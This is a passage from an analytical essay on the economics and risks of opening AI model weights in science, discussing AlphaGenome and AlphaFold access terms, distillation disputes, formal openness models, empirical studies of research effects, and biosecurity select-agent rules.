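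Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) contains the broadest ban on training. Google promises not to claim ownership of original outputs, but forbids using them to train machine learning models except where the terms allow it. The terms count a separate model trained to behave like AlphaGenome as a derivative, even if the two share no weights. Other clauses let users distribute derivatives to non-commercial organisations, so it is unclear whether a university may train such a model. A careful university might avoid doing so, as some scientists avoided uses of Celera's data that the company's contract may have permitted.

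Google can also end a user's right to use AlphaGenome at any time, after which the user must delete all copies. A laboratory that keeps the weights on its own disk can therefore still lose the model by Google's legal decision, although a network failure would not affect it. The terms, unlike DuPont's agreement with NIH, set no end date for the restrictions.

These clauses probably matter less when a company can repeat an academic's prediction with a substitute model such as Boltz-2. An output that is itself the invention, such as a new enzyme, is harder to replace because another model would probably design a different one.

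### Distillation and the dispute of July 2026

In distillation, a developer sends many inputs to an existing model, records the answers, and trains a new model to give similar ones. This can work through an API, without access to the original weights, so an API protects a model's owner from imitation less well than it seems to. Mouse breeding has no equivalent, since nobody could reconstruct an OncoMouse from the results of experiments on it.

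Developers also distil their own models. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 partly on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's most confident predictions, according to Understanding AI. The restriction on AlphaFold 3's outputs prevents others from training a competing model on its predictions.

In July 2026, distillation became part of a dispute over Chinese open-weight models. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using them, and on 24 July a group of companies defended open weights in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories describe distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models, and part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate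 concern but oppose sweeping restrictions on the technique.

Dario Amodei replied in a statement from Anthropic, which had not signed. He argues that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers partly evade US limits on chip exports. In his view, distillation can bring those developers within a few months of the leading American models, though not ahead. He wants the government to deter "industrial-scale distillation", whether or not the resulting models have open weights, because he thinks an authoritarian state could use the models for military power and repression.

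The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Amodei endorses the letter's call for targeted legal and commercial measures, and neither side wants a general ban on open weights. They disagree mainly about how serious the problem is. Both have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many signatories sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from cheap open models. Google signed the letter but restricts distillation of its own biological models. These positions are consistent only if contracts may forbid what the letter defends in general.

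Neither document defines the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate distillation. For scientists, it matters whether a rule targets the technique or the conduct. A rule against fake accounts and mass extraction would rarely affect a university, but a rule against training on another model's outputs could stop a laboratory from making a small, cheap version of a large model for one kind of protein. The strongest argument for some protection is that companies have less reason to pay to develop a model if a competitor can copy most of its abilities for a fraction of the training cost.

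### Who would still build the tools

Aghion contrasts two views of what openness does to the incentive to create research tools. According to the appropriability view, people invest in early research only if they can capture enough of what it later earns. A 2008 draft of the mouse study by Murray and colleagues formalises this for research in two stages. In simplified notation, the value of starting is:

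p × (pV − w − ψ) − w

Here *p* is each stage's chance of success, *V* the value of a finished product, *w* the researcher's wage at each stage, and *ψ* (psi) the amount that openness shifts from the first stage's owner to whoever completes the second. With p = 0.5, V = 100 and w = 10, starting is worth 10 without openness. That value falls to zero when ψ reaches 20, and nobody starts if ψ is higher.

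The control-rights view focuses on who chooses the research. Scientists value freedom, so a company that wants to direct their work has to pay them more. The extra pay is worthwhile when the research is close to a product, but not when it is early and its returns are remote and uncertain. Universities can do that early research more cheaply. Openness helps at this stage because researchers who are free to choose their projects use other people's tools to start lines of work that the owner would never have ordered.

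In the draft, openness can also help the owner of the first stage by making it easier to find someone who can take the idea further, so the net effect on early research could be positive or negative. But academics don't always behave as the control-rights view suggests. Claus Wilke, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Understanding AI that researchers who predict how drugs bind to proteins had kept their code private for decades in the hope of making money from it.

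Murray and colleagues found that the mouse agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which counts against a strong form of the appropriability view. But the finding may not apply to large AI models. Many of the mice came from publicly funded academics, who needed them for their own experiments and earned credit when others used them. Companies that train large models have to recover the cost from customers or investors.

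The formula above includes only the cost of wages. If starting the project also required a training run that cost 8, openness would stop it once ψ passed 4 instead of 20. A scientific foundation model therefore doesn't fit either view well, because it supports early, exploratory research but can cost as much as a late-stage industrial project.

The count of new mice also doesn't show whether the invention of new methods changed. DuPont had developed Cre-lox years before the agreements and could not take back that investment, but an AI company deciding whether to train its next model can respond to a change in access policy by spending less. DuPont kept its right to charge companies, so the finding doesn't show what happens when a tool's owner loses that income too.

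### A formal model of who stays and who switches

Xu and colleagues examine how a commercial developer chooses between openness and control. Their model has two periods. In the first, a developer sets a high or low fee and decides how open to make its AI model, and a second company, the deployer, adapts the AI model into a product. In the second period, a rival developer offers an alternative, and the deployer stays or switches.

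Openness makes the original model easier to adapt, but it also makes switching easier because the deployer can reuse public tools and information with the rival's model. Experience has the opposite effect, because what the deployer learns about the original model doesn't help with the rival's. If *η* (eta) is openness, *Q* the deployer's effort in the first period and *k* the strength of this learning, the deployer stays when:

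k × Q ≥ η

As learning strengthens, the developer first makes the model less open, then more open. When learning is weak, it opens the model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. When learning is stronger, it restricts openness to keep the deployer. When learning is stronger still, it cuts the fee to encourage use, and the resulting experience lets it open the model further without losing the deployer.

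The main policy result is that requiring openness can backfire, because a developer that can no longer keep the deployer has no reason to offer a low introductory fee. The example below uses values from one of the paper's figures, with k set at 0.26.

| | Developer chooses | Full openness required |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (maximum 1.5) | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period adaptation | 5.4 | 3.1 |
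| Second-period adaptation | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

In this example, the requirement barely changes openness, but the fee rises fivefold and total welfare falls by 3 per cent. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. With these values, it occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4 per cent of the range the model covers. From 0.19 to 0.257, the requirement raises welfare. Below 0.19, it changes nothing. The example shows that a trap is possible but doesn't establish that one is likely.

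The trap depends on the assumption that experience with one model is of little use with another. Xu and colleagues find that the trap can disappear when the deployer can transfer what it has learned. Such transfer is probably common in biology, where a laboratory's main asset is its own measurements, which it can use to tune a different model. Prompts and software built around one language model are harder to transfer.

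### A formal model of an openness rule

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, add a regulator. It announces how open a model must be to count as open source and sets a penalty for models that fall short. A "generalist" company and a "specialist" bargain over how to divide revenue. The generalist then chooses an openness level, *ω* (omega), from 0 to 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model. The improvement is:

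ω × (1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) ÷ 2

In this formula, *δ* (delta) is the generalist's bargained share of revenue and *c* is the cost of running the model. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.01, the specialist improves performance by 0.03 when openness is 0.1, by 0.19 when it is 0.5, and by about 0.5 when the model is fully open. Openness encourages adaptation because it makes the work cheaper and lets the specialist keep more of the revenue.

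Without regulation, companies tend to keep strong models closed because these earn enough without outside improvement. The effect of a rule requiring openness depends on how good the model already is. If the model is weak, a suitable rule can benefit both the generalist that built it and the specialist that adapts it, because the specialist's improvements add so much. If the model is stronger, the rule can still increase adaptation, but at the generalist's expense. If the penalty is too small for the standard it enforces, the generalist pays it and stays closed, so the rule does harm without making the model more open. If the penalty and the standard are both too high, the generalist withdraws the model.

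Qiu and colleagues assume that the generalist has already built the model before the regulator announces the rule. In one of their examples, the generalist earns 0.49 without regulation. Suppose an openness rule reduced this to 0.30. Under their assumptions, the generalist would still release the model, because withdrawing it would earn nothing. But a company that knew about the rule in advance would not spend 0.40 to train a model, although it would have done so without the rule. Openness could then increase adaptation of every existing model while fewer new ones appeared.

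The model may also overstate how much the owner loses by being open. In it, a fully open generalist earns only reputational benefits, but Alibaba releases Qwen's weights and still charges customers for hosting and running the models. Xu and colleagues allow for such sales, but they hold the underlying model's capability fixed and leave out research spending. A regulator therefore can't use either paper to estimate how many models companies would stop building.

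### How drug companies paid for an open model

OpenFold shows that a tool's users can fund it without owning it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist now at Columbia University, co-founded the project in 2021 to build open reproductions of Google DeepMind's structure predictors. Understanding AI reports that drug companies came to support it because they didn't want to depend on Google. In return for money and computing power, they get early access to the models and a vote on research priorities. OpenFold then releases the models to everyone, with the training data and code.

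This arrangement reduces the usual incentive to let others pay for a public good. A company that contributes nothing can still use the released model, but it gets the model later and has no influence over what OpenFold builds. OpenFold's business manager estimated that the project had used about $17 million of donated computing, most of it to create training data. That averages around $460,000 for each of the 37 participants mentioned in the article. According to the article, this is cheaper than licensing a model from a commercial supplier.

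The full release also made other research possible. Because OpenFold had its own training code, its team could study how the first model learned, and found that it reached 90 per cent of its final accuracy in the first 3 per cent of training. Researchers who had only AlphaFold 2's finished weights could not have observed its training this way. Meta also used parts of OpenFold's design in a protein model of its own.

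The method has limits as a replacement for commercial investment. OpenFold reproduced tools that Google DeepMind had already shown to work, so its funders took less risk than the original developer. A few dozen companies with the same need and large research budgets can split $17 million, but it would be harder to find enough such backers for a general-purpose model that costs hundreds of millions. The project was also slower than its commercial competitors. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, and 17 months passed before OpenFold released a preview of its version. By then, Boltz-1, an open model from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been available to drug companies for 11 months.

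## What studies of AI models show about openness

With AlphaFold 2, economists can study an AI model directly instead of extrapolating from research on mice. In November 2020, Google DeepMind showed that the model could predict protein structures almost as accurately as experiments, which surprised most structural biologists. In July 2021, it published the code and launched the free AlphaFold database with about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later, the database held more than 200 million. Several groups have measured what scientists did next. Their results support premise 1 for at least one AI model, but they are weaker evidence about openness than they first appear.

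### Proteins with and without a known structure

AlphaFold 2's predictions gave biologists much more new information about proteins with no experimental structure than about those that already had one, for which a prediction added little. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used this difference to measure the model's effect. Their sample has 546,646 proteins from a curated database in which only about 8 per cent of proteins had an experimental structure before the release. They used proportional difference-in-differences to compare research on these "solved" proteins with research on the unsolved ones from 2017 to 2024. They excluded papers that reported structures because they wanted to know what other biologists did with the new information.

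After AlphaFold's release, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on the solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the increase was 35 to 40 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. Papers on unsolved proteins were about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold in 2024, which makes an unrelated cause less plausible. The estimate drops to 7 to 17 per cent if a protein counts as solved whenever scientists had the structure of a loosely similar protein.

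These are relative increases, so some of the change may come from biologists switching between proteins. In the mouse study, the comparison group was so large that switching would barely have altered its size. In Hill and Stein's study, the two groups had roughly similar totals, because solved proteins are few but each had 9 to 18 times as many papers as an unsolved one. If each group has 100 papers a year and biologists move 10 of them from solved to unsolved proteins, the ratio becomes 110 to 90, an apparent increase of 22 per cent, even though the total number of papers hasn't changed. The results are good evidence that AlphaFold 2 changed what biologists studied, but weaker evidence that it increased total research.

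AlphaFold did not replace experiments. Biologists kept depositing new structures in the Protein Data Bank at almost the same rate, and leading journals kept publishing them. Many used AlphaFold's predictions to help with their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, biologists can work out a structure from the data much more easily if they start from a similar one. They used to have no such starting point for proteins without a known close relative. By early 2024, among X-ray structures of these proteins with a reported starting model, more than half had used an AlphaFold prediction.

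Hill and Stein measured early drug research by published tests of whether small molecules act on a protein, and found no shift towards the unsolved proteins. They suggest that biologists must first learn what a protein does and whether it matters in disease. Their explanation may be right, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. Only 1 per cent of the proteins had any such tests, and drug companies keep many of their results private.

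### More experiments on familiar proteins

In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) calculated the share of amino acids in each of 530,495 proteins that AlphaFold 2 had placed with enough confidence for experimenters to use. They then tested whether the number of deposited experimental structures rose more after 2021 for proteins with a larger share.

Total deposits rose by 41 per cent for a protein with full coverage relative to one with none. Follow-up deposits, meaning further structures of proteins that scientists had already solved, rose by 64 per cent. Few proteins have no coverage, so comparing the best-predicted quarter with the worst-predicted quarter is more realistic. That comparison gives increases of 14 per cent in total deposits and 21 per cent in follow-up deposits.

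The 41 per cent figure seems to conflict with Hill and Stein's finding that experimental work hardly changed. But Mohnen and Gans's method removes any change that affected all proteins equally, so the figure could also come from experimenters moving from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. It also depends on their adjustments. In the raw data, total deposits rose most for the worst-predicted proteins, which Mohnen and Gans attribute partly to advances in electron microscopy that helped with large and awkward proteins. The rise in follow-up deposits appears even in the raw data.

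First deposits, which give a protein its first experimental structure, did not increase. For fully covered proteins, the yearly chance of one was 31 per cent lower than before the release. Mohnen and Gans advise caution about this number because they also found a decline when they ran the same test as if the release had happened in 2016, so part of the fall had begun before AlphaFold 2 existed. The first deposits that scientists did make were more often for proteins with a close relative whose structure had already been solved.

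The content of the deposits changed in the same direction. Structures that showed a known protein in a new shape rose by 41 per cent, and structures of proteins bound to biologically relevant molecules rose by 22 per cent. First structures from a family of similar proteins fell by 49 per cent, and structures with an entirely new fold fell by 62 per cent. Mohnen and Gans worry about this because today's experiments supply the training data for later models. A laboratory that solves an unusual protein helps those models most where they are weakest, but gets little of the benefit itself.

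### Researchers who chose to use the model

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, compared researchers rather than proteins. They followed researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2 and those who built on three other kinds of recent advance: other AI methods for protein prediction, prediction methods without AI, and other innovations in structural biology. They measured each group against a baseline of ordinary structural biology. They chose highly cited advances with a similar mix of citations for method and for background.

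These extra groups are useful because people who adopt any new tool early may already be unusually productive. Papers that built on AlphaFold 2 received more citations than the baseline, but papers that built on the other advances showed a similar increase of 25 to 30 per cent, so the increase can't be credited to AlphaFold 2 in particular. The evidence is stronger for experimental structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more of them, a larger increase than for users of the other advances, and their structures were more unusual.

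Even so, the researchers chose whether to use AlphaFold 2. A laboratory about to study a difficult protein has good reason to use the model, and might have submitted more structures anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers, which reduces this problem but doesn't account for their research plans. Google DeepMind supported the work, though the pair state that their lab kept full control of the analysis, and they describe the findings as "not conclusive". None of their comparison groups distinguishes open tools from restricted ones.

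### Whether research became more varied

In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Mohnen and Gans. They measured how often experimenters worked on a protein from a group of similar proteins that nobody had solved before. This share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold 2's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above its earlier trend.

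The studies use the word "variety" for different things:

| Study | Measure of variety | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues (mice) | New keywords in papers citing a mouse | Affected mice and other mice | Increase |
| Hill and Stein | Papers about unsolved proteins | Unsolved and solved proteins | Increase |
| Mohnen and Gans | First structures from a protein family | Well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins | Decrease |
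| Sun and colleagues | Share of experimental work on new protein groups | Before and after the release | Decline stopped |

Some of these results are compatible. Biologists can write more papers about unsolved proteins while experimenters return to familiar ones, because the biologists may need only a free prediction. Sun and colleagues also found that papers drawing on structural knowledge shifted towards genes with no experimental structure, which agrees with Hill and Stein. The mouse result is also compatible with Mohnen and Gans's. If an experimenter shows how a well-known protein binds a new drug, Mohnen and Gans count this as deeper work on a familiar subject, but a similar project in the mouse study could have added new keywords.

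The disagreement about new protein families is harder to explain. Sun and colleagues found that the change was concentrated among well-predicted proteins, which is where Mohnen and Gans found fewer first structures. Sun and colleagues use the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without AlphaFold 2, but that trend may be a poor guide because a falling share has to level off eventually. They reply that papers citing AlphaFold account for most of the extra novelty. But scientists working on a new kind of protein have the most reason to use and cite the model, so this pattern could appear even if the model had not influenced their choice of protein. Mohnen and Gans's estimate includes some of the decline that had started earlier. AlphaFold 2 probably widened the range of proteins that biologists write about, but its effect on the range of proteins whose structures experimenters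 solve is still unclear.

### A new capability and its release

A more important limitation for access policy is that all these studies measure the effect of a new capability that was also free. Murray and colleagues could measure the effect of access terms because the mice in the earlier study already existed when their terms changed. AlphaFold 2, however, became open only eight months after its capabilities were first made public.

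| Event | What the tool could do | Change in outsiders' access |
|---|---|---|
| Cre-lox agreement, 1998 | Same as before | From a strict licence to cheap mice on standard terms |
| AlphaFold 2 release, 2021 | New | From none to free code and predictions |
| AlphaFold 3 server, 2024 | New | From none to a restricted service |
| AlphaFold 3 weights for academics | Same as before | From a restricted service to a copy on request |

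Hill and Stein's data cannot show how much of the 22 per cent rise in research on unsolved proteins was due to AlphaFold 2's openness. Google DeepMind could have kept the model on its own computers and answered biologists' requests through a cheap API. If research had then risen by 15 per cent, openness would have added only about 6 per cent (1.22 ÷ 1.15). If biologists had ignored the API, openness would have been responsible for the whole 22 per cent.

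The eight-month gap does not solve the problem. During those months, almost nobody outside the company could use the model, so a comparison would show the difference between no access and free access. The gap is also short for structural biology, where the median time from collecting experimental data to depositing a structure is 11 months.

It is also unclear which part of the release mattered. Hill and Stein date the effect from the day the predicted structures became available, and a biologist can look up a structure without the code or the weights. Their result may therefore be a better argument for publishing a model's outputs than for publishing the model. The database of structures also left out viral proteins for safety reasons, so their main estimate doesn't cover research on viruses.

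### A comparison that could separate them

AlphaFold 3 is a more promising case because the model existed before academics could get its weights. As Mohnen and Gans note, Google DeepMind first offered it in 2024 through a restricted, non-commercial server. An economist could compare academic projects that needed a binding molecule the server lacked with projects the server could already handle. If the number of papers from the first group grew faster once academics had the weights, the difference in growth would be an estimate of what the wider access added.

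Several things could distort this comparison. Some academics could have done the same work with Boltz-1, which appeared about six months after the announcement of AlphaFold 3. Projects that began on the server would often be published only after the weights were available. Academics may have postponed projects until they could get the weights, as some may have done before the OncoMouse agreement. Interest in the missing molecules could also have grown for reasons unrelated to the weights, and the 2024 Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2's developers drew attention to the whole field.

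The result would also apply only to the kind of access academics received. AlphaFold 3's terms rule out fine-tuning and commercial use, so the comparison would not measure any benefit from adapting a model and would provide little evidence about companies.

A developer could produce better evidence by choosing at random which approved universities receive the weights first, while the others keep using the API. Both groups would have the same model at the same time, so only their type of access would differ. Some laboratories would wait for the weights, but probably no longer than during an ordinary staged release. The wait would need to be long enough for the two groups' research to diverge, and economists would have to track early signs such as new projects and preprints.

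### What researchers do with the weights of language models

Without such an experiment, one can still ask which research would be impossible without a model's weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, did this for language models. Working at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, they took eight families of open-weight models and read the most-cited papers that mentioned each in the title or abstract. They found 258 cases, published from 2019 to 2024, in which researchers had needed the weights. These fell into seven types of use:

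| Use | Share of the 258 | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining the model's internal workings | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compressing the model so that it runs on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Modifying it in other ways | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining on large amounts of general data | 8% | No |
| Combining it with other models | 8% | No |
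| Testing it on different hardware | 1% | No |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many papers are counted in more than one category. Miller and colleagues also found 137 cases in which researchers had used closed models. In almost all of them, the researchers only prompted the model and studied or used its answers. The exceptions were eight papers whose researchers fine-tuned a model through OpenAI's API, and Miller and colleagues found these only by searching for that use. The API limited how much data researchers could upload and showed them very little of what changed inside the model.

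This is better evidence about openness than the AlphaFold studies provide, because it identifies work that an API could not have supported. For example, researchers at Ohio State University built a set of chemistry problems and fine-tuned several open-weight models on it. One of these models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading closed models of the time, on many chemistry tasks. The researchers could not have freely adapted and compared several models in this way if every developer had kept its weights private.

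But the study can't show how much research the weights added. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model, so the 67 per cent is a share of the papers that needed weights, not of all research with open models. The totals of 258 and 137 also don't show which kind of model is more useful, because the search covered eight open families and mainly two closed ones. Most of the papers were in computer science. Compression and hardware tests mainly help people who study or build AI, while a biologist is more likely to care about fine-tuning. Because 87 per cent of the papers had at least one author at an educational institution, releasing weights only to vetted researchers might have supported much of the same work.

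### What researchers choose when they have a choice

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, examined a much larger sample of 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a language model in their research. Software identified the model names in each paper and classified each model as used or only mentioned. Dunivin focused on papers that used a single family of models, since authors who compare many models routinely include open ones. Of the single-family papers from the first half of 2026, 44.0 per cent used an open-weight family.

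This looks like a growing demand for openness, but the details suggest otherwise. Half of the open-weight papers used Alibaba's Qwen, and use of Meta's Llama fell between 2025 and 2026 although its weights were still available. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated how likely different authors were to choose each kind of model in 2026:

| Authors | Chinese open-weight model | Other open-weight model |
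|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Researchers at Chinese institutions used slightly fewer of the other open-weight models than researchers elsewhere, so valuing openness more would not by itself explain their choices. Dunivin concludes that researchers choose a model for a combination of features, including quality, price and language, and acknowledges that the data cannot separate these from openness. The study also records which models researchers used but not how they accessed them, so someone who used Qwen through a hosting company's API counts as an open-weight user even if they never downloaded the weights.

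### Why counts of users are not effects

Supporters of openness often cite much simpler numbers, such as counts of citations and downloads. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that more than 35,000 papers had cited AlphaFold and more than 200,000 had used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that leading AI companies should have to release small open versions of their largest models, and call the response to Meta's LLaMA a "natural experiment". They list about 15,800 citations of the original LLaMA paper, 7.7 million downloads of the most popular version and more than 60 safety studies that used models derived from it.

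A natural experiment needs a comparison group, like the knock-out mice in the mouse study, and the LLaMA figures have none. They show that many people used the models, but not what those people would have done if Meta had kept the weights private.

Many researchers who use an open-weight model would probably have used something else if it had not been released. Suppose 100 papers use such a model. Without it, 60 of the research teams would have used a different open model, 25 would have managed with an API, and 15 would have dropped the project. In that case, the release added only 15 of the 100 papers, plus whatever the other 85 gained from having a more suitable model. Llama's later decline suggests that such switching is common. Among papers that used several families of models, Dunivin found that the share using Llama fell from 58.7 per cent in 2024 to 41.3 per cent in 2026, while the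 share using Qwen rose to 62.1 per cent.

A count can also be too low. Meta's decision may have encouraged other companies to release their own weights, and papers that used those models would not appear in LLaMA's total. Neither error has a predictable size, so a developer can't correct a download count by subtracting a fixed percentage. It would have to ask its users which alternatives they had and what they could not have done with those alternatives.

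## Dual use and the harms the mouse studies did not count

Citations show how much research followed from a tool. To claim that easier access did more good than harm, an economist would also need to measure the harm and express both in the same unit. The mouse study could leave harm out with little error, because an engineered mouse that is prone to tumours is of little use to anyone who wants to hurt people. For an AI model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, the harm may be larger than any of the benefits.

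Watching for harm for a few years wouldn't supply the missing evidence, because the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose a tool has been available for 30 years and nobody has caused a disaster with it. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that record rules out only an annual probability of disaster above about 10 per cent. Ruling out a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year would take around 30,000 years without a disaster.

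### Pathogens as research tools

Some biological research materials could cause grave harm, and the ATCC, the repository that Furman and Stern studied, once sent plague bacteria to a man with ties to a white supremacist group. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how the man, Larry Wayne Harris of Ohio, who had microbiology training, ordered three vials in 1995. The ATCC supplied only established laboratories, so Harris pretended to run one. His remarks on the phone made the staff suspicious, and police recovered the unopened vials from his car. No law prohibited him from acquiring the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

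A 1996 law then led to a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. From 1997, anyone who sent or received a listed agent had to register. In 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people and killed five. When the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held anthrax, the register was probably incomplete, because it covered only those that had transferred the bacteria since 1997. Under the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a bioterrorism act of 2002, laboratories had to register what they possessed, and their staff had to pass a security check. By the end of 2012, the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities.

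This is managed access to a physical tool, and it is a better guide than the mouse agreements to the possible downsides of restrictions on dangerous models.

In 2010, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how the rules affected anthrax and Ebola research. They found that the number of papers published each year rose markedly after the rules took effect. New scientists entered the field, though many did not stay, and the work spread to more institutions. Collaboration with foreign laboratories declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) adds that scientists did not leave the field en masse and no "gatekeeper" institutions emerged, although both problems had been predicted.

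However, each million dollars of funding produced far fewer papers. Dias and colleagues used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that was not on the list, for comparison:

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

They summarised this as a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of select-agent research. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole rise. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure, as in a proportional difference-in-differences, leaves a 3.7-fold rise for anthrax and a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola.

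Researchers blamed the rules for much of the expense. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman reports that some scientists said paperwork made their work take twice as long, and that research money went on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, said that clearance to enter its highest-security area took about a month in 1998. New staff later waited six to nine months to enter even the training laboratory. Still, in a survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of investigators said that these agents should be regulated.

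### How much of the cost came from the rules

Funding surged at the same time. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the main US funder of infectious disease research spent $200 million on biodefence research in 2001 and later averaged about $1.6 billion a year. Papers appear years after the grants that pay for them, so a sudden rise in funding lowers the number of papers per dollar even if researchers are just as productive.

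In an invented example, a field receives $10 million a year, and each million yields 17 papers three years later, or 170 papers a year. Its funding then rises eightfold to $80 million a year. It still publishes 170 papers a year for the first three years after the increase, then 1,360 a year. Over the first seven years at the higher funding, it receives $560 million and publishes 5,950 papers, or about 11 per million, down from 17 solely because of the delay.

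That explains a large part of the fall in anthrax research, but not the whole fall to 3. Other causes may account for some of the rest. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, or the rising cost of laboratory animals and of animal studies in high-security laboratories. A budget eight times as large would also have paid for less promising projects. The comparison with *Klebsiella* accounts for changes that affected all of microbiology, such as universities charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants, but not for a boom in biodefence. The rules probably made research more expensive, but the study can't show by how much.

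It also didn't measure the harm the rules prevented. According to Morse, laboratories reported no thefts to the government between 2004 and 2010. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 transfers, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed that sample. These figures would be the same whether the rules deterred every thief or there were none to deter. The rules also have known limits, since the anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, where an insider could have had approved access, and many of the listed agents occur in nature.

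Dias and colleagues estimated the losses from restricting access, and Murray and colleagues estimated the gains from easing it. Neither study estimated the possible benefits of restriction, so neither can show whether a restriction was worthwhile.

### From vials to files

Controls on models would restrict information, which biosecurity policy has rarely tried to do. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that, before 2001, proposals in Western countries focused on who could obtain pathogens and how they were transferred, and seldom on knowledge. The select-agent list has since come slightly closer to controlling information. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, explains that the list covers synthetic genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. But this material is still a physical substance that someone has to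 store and ship.

Much of the expense of the select-agent rules came from physical custody. A university that gives its biologists access to a model through an API doesn't need guards, extra walls or a count of every sample. It would still face identity checks, waiting times and difficulty working with foreign colleagues. Managed access would therefore probably raise the cost of research with a model by less than a factor of 3.7, though a badly run approval system could still delay a project by months.

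The controls would also differ in how well they work. An inventory can reveal a missing vial but not a copied weights file, because the original stays in place. But the owner of a hosted model can see every request, while no regulator can watch every experiment that an approved laboratory runs on a pathogen.

The rules at first applied the same controls to every listed agent, which made legitimate work on the less dangerous ones harder than it needed to be. After an executive order in 2010, the government reserved its strictest requirements for 13 agents. A single set of controls for all biological AI models would probably repeat the mistake, even though models are not physical.

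### Weighing research against added risk

Whether to post a model's weights or manage access to them depends on three quantities. Open weights are the better choice when:

R > Δp × H

*R* is the yearly value of the research that open weights would support beyond what managed access does. *Δp* is how much open weights would raise the annual probability of a catastrophe, compared with managed access, and *H* is the cost of that catastrophe. Both sides are in dollars per year.

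The following figures are invented to show how the comparison works. Suppose open weights would support research worth $300 million a year, and managed access would deliver two-thirds of that. Managing access then loses research worth $100 million a year. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the two options break even at:

$100 million ÷ $1 trillion = 1 in 10,000 a year

Managed access is better if posting the weights raises the probability of a catastrophe by more than this. For a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the threshold would be 1 in 100,000.

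The mouse results could help estimate only *R*, and they would first need all the adjustments for barriers, computing and API access that models require. If everyone doubled their estimate of *R* because of these results, the threshold would move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. This change is small when informed people can disagree about *Δp* by a factor of a hundred.

Being fairly sure that a model is harmless isn't enough either. Someone might be 90 per cent confident that posting the weights adds no risk, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that it adds a risk of 1 in 500 a year. The average added risk is then 1 in 5,000 a year, which is twice the threshold. On these figures, the person should favour managed access even though they think open weights would probably do no harm.

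Substitutes and defensive uses can reverse the answer. The last row of the table assumes that other sources already create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion attack.

| Case | Research gained by opening | Expected harm added by opening | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening adds 1 in 20,000 | $100 million | $50 million | Open |
| Opening adds 1 in 5,000 | $100 million | $200 million | Managed |
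| The same, but another open model already supplies half the research and 90% of the risk | $50 million | $20 million | Open |
| Opening adds 1 in 5,000, but helps defenders cut the damage of any attack by 10% | $100 million | $80 million | Open |

In the last row, expected harm under managed access is $1,000 million a year. Opening the weights raises the total chance of an attack to 1.2 in 1,000 but reduces the damage to $900 billion, so expected harm is $1,080 million. The defensive benefit is large because it applies to attacks that don't involve this model. Opening the weights would break even if defenders cut the damage by a little over 8 per cent.

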